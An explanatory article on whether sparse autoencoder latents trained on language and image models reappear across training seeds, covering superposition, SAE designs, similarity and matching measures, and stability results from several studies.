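# Are sparse autoencoder features stable one by one or only in groups, and how should a model's concepts be counted?

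## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would make it stable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long list of parts, called features, and reconstructs each snapshot of the larger model's activity by adding up a few of them. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, therefore often treat the list as an inventory of the model's concepts. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on whether training another SAE on the same activity produces the same list.

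### Activations, directions and superposition

At every layer of a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that later layers take as input. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions.

The linear representation hypothesis gives these arrows a simple make-up. Each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has a direction of its own. An activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

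$$h \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

where nearly all of the $z_i$ are zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an illustration. Its vector should contain a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for championship matches, one for events in England, one for decisive victories, and not much else out of an enormous stock. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, boil the hypothesis down to three conditions: far more directions than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles to one another, and few of them in use at once. It is still a hypothesis. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, cite work that found circular and helical arrangements inside transformers, which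 single directions describe badly.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

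Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can filter out this interference only when few features are active together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the interference as distortion that comes with greater capacity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a version of the toy network, in which all features matter equally, that can represent more features than it has dimensions and still leave some out. So even a complete list of the features in the data would not be enough to determine how many the network represents. Experimenters can check which features a toy model represents because they know which ones are in its data, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

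### What the autoencoder computes

Superposition needs sparsity, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) looks for a set of directions that can rebuild every activation using only a few at a time, in the hope that these directions are the model's features. This is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, and classical solvers run a fresh optimisation for each activation. Mencattini and colleagues explain that an SAE instead uses one trained encoder to predict the answer in a single pass, though the answer is sometimes worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this weaker method partly because a stronger solver might find features that the model itself cannot use.

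In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and $z$ holds one non-negative number for each latent. A latent is a learned part of the SAE with an activation rule (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its bias, and the function $\sigma$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The latents together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, if there is one, penalises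 too much latent activity.

Designs differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse. The early ones set $\sigma$ to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and add an L1 penalty, the sum of all the entries of $z$. The penalty pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active. It works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains, training could lower the penalty by making $z$ small and the directions long. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* proposed, gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty is the number of active latents.

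A toy case in two dimensions makes the division of labour visible. Take the activation $h = (3, 4)$ and three latents with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and leave out the biases. Then $3d_1 + 4d_2$ rebuilds $h$ exactly, and so does $5d_3$. So does every mixture

$$(3-0.6t)\,d_1 + (4-0.8t)\,d_2 + t\,d_3, \qquad 0 \le t \le 5.$$

All of these have zero reconstruction error, but sparsity can be used to choose among them. The L1 penalty is $7 - 0.4t$, which falls from 7 to 5 as the third latent replaces the other two, leaving only one latent active.

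The encoder still has to compute that answer. Suppose it measures how far $h$ extends along each decoder direction, as Gao and colleagues' encoder does at initialisation, and gets 3, 4 and 5. Plain ReLU keeps all three values, so the reconstruction is $(6, 8)$, twice as long as it should be. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5 and reconstructs $(3, 4)$, as does JumpReLU with its thresholds at 4.5. A bias of −4 would set the first two latents to zero in a ReLU encoder, but it would also reduce the third from 5 to 1. Training can correct some of this by adjusting the encoder weights. JumpReLU was meant to remove the trade-off between activating latents that should be off and underestimating those that should be on.

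### A latent and the feature it should capture

This example doesn't show that the model has a feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The model may instead have two features, along $d_1$ and $d_2$, which always occur together in this data in the ratio 3 to 4. The third latent would still give the sparsest description, and more data of the same kind could not reveal the mistake. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might coin the single word "sidewalktree". They expect the combined word to become less efficient than two separate words once trees and sidewalks also appear separately.

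Bolik and colleagues use "latent" for the direction that an SAE learns and "feature" for the thing the model operates on. Most papers call both features, so readers can mistake a statement about the dictionary width a researcher chose for a statement about the model.

A feature of the model itself is harder to define than it looks. Elhage and colleagues worked with the definition of a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they warned that this was slightly circular. They also considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". Another option was to include only properties that people understand, but a protein-folding model may well use a chemical regularity that nobody has grasped yet. A feature that a person can describe in words is a concept, and concepts are what most people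 want to count. The working definition makes recurrence part of being a feature, but this is recurrence across networks, not across SAEs trained on one network.

A latent's label can also fail to match what the latent does. Gao and colleagues describe an example from earlier work on automatic explanations, where a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. Two latents can therefore share a label without doing the same thing.

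### Stable under what change?

A latent is stable if it survives some change, and researchers have tried several changes that test quite different things. The cleanest is a new seed, which sets the random starting point of training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) also kept the data and its order fixed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If a latent disappears in such a test, the change in initial weights is the cause. Sharing a seed, on the other hand, can make latents look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from one seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers to match latents across the model's layers.

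Training on a new sample of data is a harsher test, and its results are harder to interpret. An SAE trained on medical records may lack a latent for tennis because the records never mention it. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, and they predict that a pair of SAEs will agree only on features that are common in both training samples. They also varied the width from 512 to 131,072 latents. A latent can disappear in a wider SAE because there is room to split it into several narrower latents, whereas a change in starting weights can remove a latent without any such split.

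Each of these changes yields a new dictionary. Rewording or slightly altering the input keeps the same dictionary and can change only which latents fire. Bolik and colleagues put nouns into a fixed sentence, added adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents stayed on at the noun. They expected the latents for "shovel" to stay on because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. But the adjective also changes the model's own activation, so a latent that switches off may correctly reflect that change. As they note, the test is also unfair to TopK autoencoders, because $k$ is fixed and a new latent can fire only if another switches off.

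### Three things called a group

If single latents are unstable, groups of them may still be stable. But "group" has three meanings in this literature, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

A cluster is a set of latents that have similar directions or tend to fire together across many inputs. Bricken and colleagues roughly pictured clusters when they plotted the latents of a 512-wide and a 4,096-wide dictionary on one flat map using UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours near. An active set is the set of latents that fire on one particular input. Bolik and colleagues call it a signature, and for a stretch of several tokens they take the union of the tokens' active sets. A subspace is everything you can build by mixing the directions of a given group of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compare subspaces across seeds.

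These three kinds of group differ even in the two-dimensional example. The active set for $(3, 4)$ under TopK with $k = 1$ contains only the third latent. The second and third directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 would mean identical), against 0.6 for the first and third and 0 for the first and second, so a cut-off of 0.75 clusters the second and third and leaves out the first. The subspace of that cluster is the whole plane, so it includes the first direction even though the cluster does not. A retrained SAE with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ in place of $d_1$ and $d_2$ would span the same plane without containing either of them. That agreement is trivial in two dimensions, because any two directions not on the same line span the plane. It is informative only when the subspace is much smaller than the space around it.

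The kind of change also determines which groups it makes sense to test. Rewording a sentence leaves the dictionary as it was, so it cannot change a subspace or a cluster built from decoder directions. Retraining numbers the latents afresh, so latent 3 in one run has no connection with latent 3 in the next. Comparing active sets between two runs therefore requires deciding which latents correspond.

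### Why the number of concepts is at stake

Paulo and Belrose credit Elhage and colleagues with the hope that one could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", perhaps as a step towards checking that a model will never lie. This assumes that there is one correct list. But in Paulo and Belrose's largest test, on the language model Llama 3 8B, two SAE training runs shared only 30% of their latents, so pooling both would give about 1.7 times as many distinct latents as either run alone. An SAE's width, or number of latents, is not independent evidence of how many features the model has, because the experimenter sets it before training. It was 4,096 in the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely and 16 million in the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

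Counting groups of latents instead of single latents would change what the number refers to. The number of clusters depends on how similar two latents must be to belong together. The size of an active set is the number of latents in use on one input, which doesn't tell us the total. The dimension of a subspace can be smaller than the number of features in it, as in the pentagon, where five features fit into two dimensions.

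There may still be a right number of features. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though seeing features recur across models inclined them towards the first view. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exactly sparse sums of fixed directions, and the features combine freely enough, only one dictionary describes the activations that sparsely. Runs would then differ because they had not fully recovered the real list of features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether a language model meets these conditions.

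Some uses of SAEs don't depend on whether their features are stable. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that a researcher did not know to look for, such as what in a news headline predicts clicks. For that purpose, one good latent is enough, even if it doesn't appear in the next run. But counting a model's concepts requires a complete list without duplicates.

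## When do two latents count as the same feature?

We need a rule for when two latents count as the same feature, both to list features without duplicates and to say that two training runs share 30% of their latents. To get that figure, Paulo and Belrose had to choose how to measure the similarity of two latents, how to pair latents across runs, and how similar a pair must be to count as shared. Other researchers have chosen differently. For one set of small SAEs, described below, the shared fraction is about 1% under one reasonable rule and about 30% under another.

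### Direction, activation and effect

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out the main ways to compare a latent $j$ in one SAE with a latent $k$ in another SAE trained at the same place in the same model. The most common is to compare decoder directions. If every direction $d$ has length 1, the similarity is

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle,$$

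which is the cosine of the angle between them. Anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model on any text.

Activation similarity depends on when the latents fire and how strongly. Writing $z_j$ for the strength of latent $j$ on an input, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs,

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

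This measure is 0 if the two latents never fire on the same input and 1 if their activation strengths are always in proportion. It can change with the evaluation text.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when each latent's contribution is missing. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation $h$ into an output, such as a score for every possible next token. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

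$$e_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h),$$

and the similarity of two such changes, with a dot for the inner product, is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_j]\,\mathbb{E}[e_k \cdot e_k]}}.$$

Comparing the effects of removing each latent is probably closest to what people mean when they say that two latents do the same thing in the model, but it takes a lot of compute because the later layers have to run again for every latent removed.

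Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even in a dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly. Suppose all activations lie along one direction and differ only in strength. One latent fires when the strength is 2 or less, and another fires when it is above 2. Their decoder directions are identical, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. The earlier example of two features that always occur together in the ratio 3 to 4 gives the opposite result. Their latents would have directions at right angles, giving a decoder similarity of 0, and proportional strengths, giving an activation similarity of 1.

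Causal similarity can also differ from decoder similarity. If the rest of the model were a fixed linear map $J$, causal similarity would equal $\rho_{\text{act}}$ multiplied by the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Two latents that never fire together would have a causal similarity of 0, whatever their directions. Two latents at right angles could have the same effect if $J$ maps both directions to the same vector. If $J$ maps the component that two directions share to zero, the latents can have exactly opposite effects even when the cosine between their directions is 0.98. Real models are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation that works when the removed contribution is small. These constructed cases show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do.

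### One-to-one pairs, nearest neighbours and the 0.7 threshold

Once there is a similarity for every possible pair, the simplest approach is nearest-neighbour matching, which matches each latent to the most similar latent in the other run. Several latents can be matched to the same neighbour. One-to-one matching instead gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently.

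The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose one run has latents A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and the cosines are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total similarity, $0.4 + 0.8$, is higher than the $0.9 + 0.2$ from the alternative. With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching counts both A latents as shared, while one-to-one matching counts only A2, even though A1 and B1 are the most similar pair.

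The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter little in practice. Paulo and Belrose ran both methods on two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. One-to-one matching paired the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbour, and the fraction of shared latents hardly changed between methods. They still prefer one-to-one matching because it prevents many latents in one run from being matched to the same latent in the other.

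Paulo and Belrose based the threshold of 0.7 on the distribution of cosines between matched pairs. It had two humps, one of close matches and one of "orphans", latents whose assigned partner was more or less unrelated. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner when matched by decoder direction and by encoder direction (the row of encoder weights that determines what a latent responds to), with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. By this rule, the two Pythia SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents.

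A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce, but it still allows two latents to differ considerably. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. However, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only 49% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. Two latents at this threshold are therefore almost certainly related, but they may not be interchangeable.

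### A single score for two dictionaries

A threshold throws away the difference between a cosine of 0.71 and one of 0.99. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, keep it by averaging over all the matched pairs. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ latents each, their score is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

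where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and the $a_i$ are decoder directions. The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same except for the order, length and sign of their directions.

Ignoring the sign is questionable for SAEs. The practice comes from independent component analysis, an older method of separating mixed signals, in which a component's sign is arbitrary. SAE latents only take non-negative strengths, so two latents that point in opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways, yet the score would treat them as a perfect match. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions stood for different features.

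The highest scores on Pythia-160M came from TopK SAEs and a closely related variant. The TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents, reached about 0.80. This can't be compared directly with the 42% figure, because the two numbers measure different things. A score of 0.80 could mean that 80% of latents have perfect partners and the rest have none, or that every latent has a partner with a cosine of exactly 0.80. A threshold of 0.7 would count 80% of latents as shared in the first case and 100% in the second. Song and colleagues' SAEs also had half as many latents as the ones behind the 42% figure and came from a different part of the network. For each design, the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest final score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

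The average also obscures how strongly similarity depends on firing frequency. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, against 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. These two groups contained only 127 and 33 latents, respectively. Most latents fired at rates in between and had average cosines of about 0.74 to 0.89.

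Song and colleagues tested whether latents with closer directions also have closer meanings. They had a language model write an explanation for each latent in a matched pair, then rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.07 and 0.11 averaged 1.7, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. This is decent evidence that the cosine tracks something a reader would recognise as meaning, though each average covers only 20 pairs. It can't confirm that 0.7 is the right threshold, because the top group spans 0.58 to 1.

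Two SAEs can score low when matched to each other even if each has found nearly all the features. In a synthetic test with 80 known features and 160 latents, Song and colleagues got a score of 0.95 when they matched each SAE to the true list, but only 0.77 when they matched two SAEs to each other. The first comparison used only the best 80 latents, whereas the second used all 160, including surplus ones that had no feature of their own to learn. With 80 latents and 800 true features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60, and there the low agreement did accompany missing features. There is no true list for a language model, so a researcher who sees only a low score between runs can't tell which of these situations produced it.

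### When one latent becomes two

One-to-one matching handles splitting poorly, where a single latent in one dictionary corresponds to several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealized case in which one SAE has a parent latent with strength $z$ and the other has two children with the same decoder direction. The children divide the parent's inputs between them and fire as strongly as the parent did. The energy of a latent is its average squared strength, $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, so each child has part of the parent's energy.

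If the parent has energy $m$ and child $i$ has energy $m_i$, then $\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{parent}}\,z_i] = m_i$, because the child fires only where the parent does and with the same strength. The activation similarity is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

Suppose the parent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and after the split one child fires with the same strength on 64 of them and the other on the remaining 36. Their similarities to the parent are $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. With a threshold of 0.7, only the larger child counts as a match, even though all three decoder directions are identical and the two children together reproduce the parent's activations. If the split were even, both children would have a similarity of 0.71 and just pass. With an even three-way split, each child would have a similarity of 0.58, and the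 parent would appear to have no match.

Decoder similarity would be 1 throughout, but one-to-one matching would still leave one child to find a partner elsewhere. Suvorikova and colleagues get round this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity is energy. Let $a_j$ be latent $j$'s share of the total energy in its own dictionary, and $b_k$ the share of latent $k$ in the other. The cost of moving energy from $j$ to $k$ is $c_{jk} = 2(1 - s(j,k))$, where $s$ is whichever similarity the researcher has chosen. The transport plan is the table $P$ that solves

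$$\min_{P \ge 0}\; \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a \otimes b), \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

The two constraints require the total leaving each latent $j$ to equal the energy of $j$, and the total reaching each latent $k$ to equal the energy of $k$. The KL term measures how far the plan is from one that ignores similarity and spreads energy in proportion to the shares. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the plan more blurred. The sum $\sum c_{jk}P_{jk}$ measures how different the dictionaries are, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s energy that goes to latent $k$.

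For the split parent, the plan has to send 64% to one child and 36% to the other, which correctly describes the split. But its transport cost depends on the similarity measure. On a scale from 0 to 2, the cost is zero with decoder similarity and $0.64 \times 0.4 + 0.36 \times 0.8 = 0.544$ with activation similarity. Transport removes the need to choose a single partner, but researchers still have to decide whether a perfect split counts as a difference.

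### What the transport plans found

Most of the detailed experiments use TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK SAEs on it, using the same data but different seeds. Each SAE had 64 latents, 16 of which fired at a time. They scored these SAEs by several rules, on stories about families and stories about animals. Some of the averages over the ten pairs of SAEs are below.

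| Rule | Family stories | Animal stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mean decoder cosine, nearest neighbour | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Share of latents with decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Mean activation similarity, one-to-one | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mean activation similarity, nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Share of latents with activation similarity of at least 0.7 | 28.7% | 30.9% |

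Switching between pairing methods moves the averages by 0.03 to 0.06, while switching from direction to activation similarity multiplies the share of matched latents by more than 25. Part of that increase is an artefact, because each latent here fires on a quarter of tokens on average, and two unrelated latents that did so at constant strength would already have an activation similarity of 0.25. Using ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first, lowers the one-to-one figure from 0.57 to 0.48. These SAEs are also unusual in having no more latents than the activation has dimensions, so the 1% result may not be typical. Even so, a threshold of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for different measures.

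With $\varepsilon$ at 0.30, the transport cost between two seeds averaged 1.03 on animal stories and 1.05 on family stories. Because of the blurring, the transport cost between an SAE and itself was about 0.38, so that is the baseline rather than zero. The gap between the topics is small but clear. When the researchers extended the test to 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of SAEs agreed less on family stories than on animal stories. The dictionaries were fixed, so the whole difference came from the text, which changed how much energy each latent carried and how often latents fired together.

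The fractions can show that a match is almost complete for one latent but only partial for the other, while a yes-or-no rule would have to give one answer for both. In one pair, both latents respond most to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, the plan sends 98.75% of one latent's energy to the other, but this makes up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's energy.

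Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The topic effect did not carry over reliably. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents, its confidence intervals included zero in all three models. But the disagreement was again disproportionately in the weak latents. The strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. This matters for counting concepts because an energy-weighted comparison gives a rare latent almost no weight, whereas a count gives every latent the same weight.

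### Does removing matched latents have the same effect?

None of these scores establishes that two matched latents have the same function in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this directly, but on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, rather than on language models. These models turn a picture into a list of vectors, mostly one for each patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired each latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, using one-to-one matching on decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

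For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output, $e_j$. Doing the same with the partner gave $e_k$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|e_k - e_j\|^2}{\sum \|e_j\|^2},$$

summed over 500 images that neither SAE had trained on. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the original change. This is stricter than causal similarity, because size counts too. A partner with the right effect at half the strength has a causal similarity of 1 but only just passes.

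The pass rates varied enormously. A match is called strong below if its decoder cosine and its encoder cosine are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Chance doesn't explain the passes. Li also matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Nor did any of 4,608 pairs made by shuffling the partners among trained latents. The pass rate is not very sensitive to the choice of 0.25 as the bound. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it rises from 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 to 16% with a bound of 0.5. Why the settings differ is less clear. The layer 6 SAEs had 552 latents active on each token, against 76 for the narrower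 SAEs at layer 11, so the low pass rate at layer 6 may reflect how densely those SAEs fired as much as the layer's depth.

Every pair that passed the test was a strong match, so a threshold of 0.7 on both cosines worked well as a first filter for discarding pairs. Meeting the threshold did not reliably show that two latents were interchangeable. Among strong matches, 41% failed the test at layer 6 of DINOv2, 21% in SigLIP and 11% in the narrower SAEs. Li also used a separate development setting to fit thresholds that predict which pairs would pass, and the best decoder threshold was 0.96.

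A little algebra explains why 0.7 is too lenient. If one compares what two latents add at the layer itself, before any later processing, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2r\,s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho_{\text{act}},$$

where $r$ is the overall strength of the partner divided by that of the original. Even with the most favourable $r$, this can't fall below $1 - (s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho_{\text{act}})^2$. To get under 0.25, the product of the two similarities has to be at least 0.87. Two latents with 0.7 on both measures have a product of 0.49 and an error of at least 0.76.

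This layer error was a good substitute for the full test. It misclassified 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine thresholds, and at layer 6 of DINOv2 it added about a hundredth of the computing time per pair. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but its advantage held on new images and on a new sample of latents. However, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images, so two latents can add nearly the same thing at one layer and still lead to different outputs.

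If many of the failures in Li's study came from latents that had split neatly in the other run, removing several latents together should reproduce the original effect. Li tried adding up as many as eight latents, and also fitting a weighted sum of the entire other dictionary. In the narrower SAEs, the first method raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,795, and the second raised it to 1,852. The gains were similarly small in the other settings. Clean splits like the 64/36 example must therefore be uncommon between these SAEs, at least among the sampled latents. They may be more common between SAEs of different widths, which Li did not compare.

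It is still unclear whether a passing pair also shares a meaning. Li tried to name latents after the objects they responded to, but more than nine in ten matched no object category well enough to get a name. Passing in every other run is also harder than passing in just one. Of the 640 latents sampled in each setting, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) had a partner with the same effect in each of the other four SAEs.

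## Do single latents reappear when the autoencoder is trained again?

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the latents in a large SAE reappear when nothing but the random seed changes. Their SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on a feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token on its own) in Llama 3 8B. They kept the figure when the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Other researchers have since reported overlaps from 1% to 93%. Much of this spread comes from how they trained their SAEs and what they counted, but some of it has no good explanation yet.

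### Two runs and nine runs

Paulo and Belrose ran most of their detailed tests on the output of the sixth feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, with 8 billion tokens of training text. Their first two SAEs there shared 42% of their latents. They then trained seven more SAEs to see whether the other 58% would reappear in other runs.

About 35% of latents were missing from all eight of the other runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, because $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. So latents must differ a great deal in how reproducible they are. The share found in only one SAE fell ever more slowly as the number of SAEs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique however many SAEs one trained, though nine runs are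 few to extrapolate from.

The latents that failed to match were often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent, then scored the explanation by how accurately it predicted which passages would activate the latent. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. A list of concepts from one training run will therefore leave out some that another run would include.

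Agreement between seeds fell when the SAEs had more latents and when TopK allowed more of them to fire on each token, and it rose with longer training. Overlap was similar across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. These comparisons changed one setting at a time, but the Llama SAEs differ from the Pythia ones in both model and width, so the drop from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to width alone.

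Earlier studies had found much more agreement between seeds. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and found that two seeds learned similar latents. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and one other as finding that GPT-2 seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. They note that the older SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, because about 26,000 of their dictionary's 46,080 latents were still firing after training. The activation function is a more plausible explanation, because when Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2, the ones with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK did, even at the same level of sparsity.

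Braun and colleagues also showed that the training goal affects whether latents reappear. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's final output, with no requirement to reconstruct its activations, SAEs from two different seeds learned quite different latents. The latents became similar again when they added a term that kept the activations in later layers close to the originals.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

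An overlap between two runs can't tell you whether a particular latent would come back usually, rarely or about half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this for every latent in an SAE. Their 96 TopK SAEs each had 16,384 latents, 64 of which fired on each token, and trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The researchers picked one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each latent in the anchor. If $X_i$ of the other SAEs contain a match for latent $i$, its estimated reappearance probability is

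$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average probability of a match was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if its probability is at least 0.95, meaning a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs, and as unstable if it is at most 0.05, meaning a match in four or fewer. By this standard, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable.

The remaining 38% of latents are in neither group, and their average probability must be around 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75. At least 1,053 latents, or 6% of the dictionary, just miss the upper cut-off, with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95. A sizeable part of the dictionary is therefore neither reliably present nor reliably absent, even though reappearance probabilities do cluster at the two ends of the range, as Gerasimov and colleagues emphasise.

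The percentages are also less exact than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, Gerasimov and colleagues report 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for what appears to be the same model, layer and width, and they don't explain the difference.

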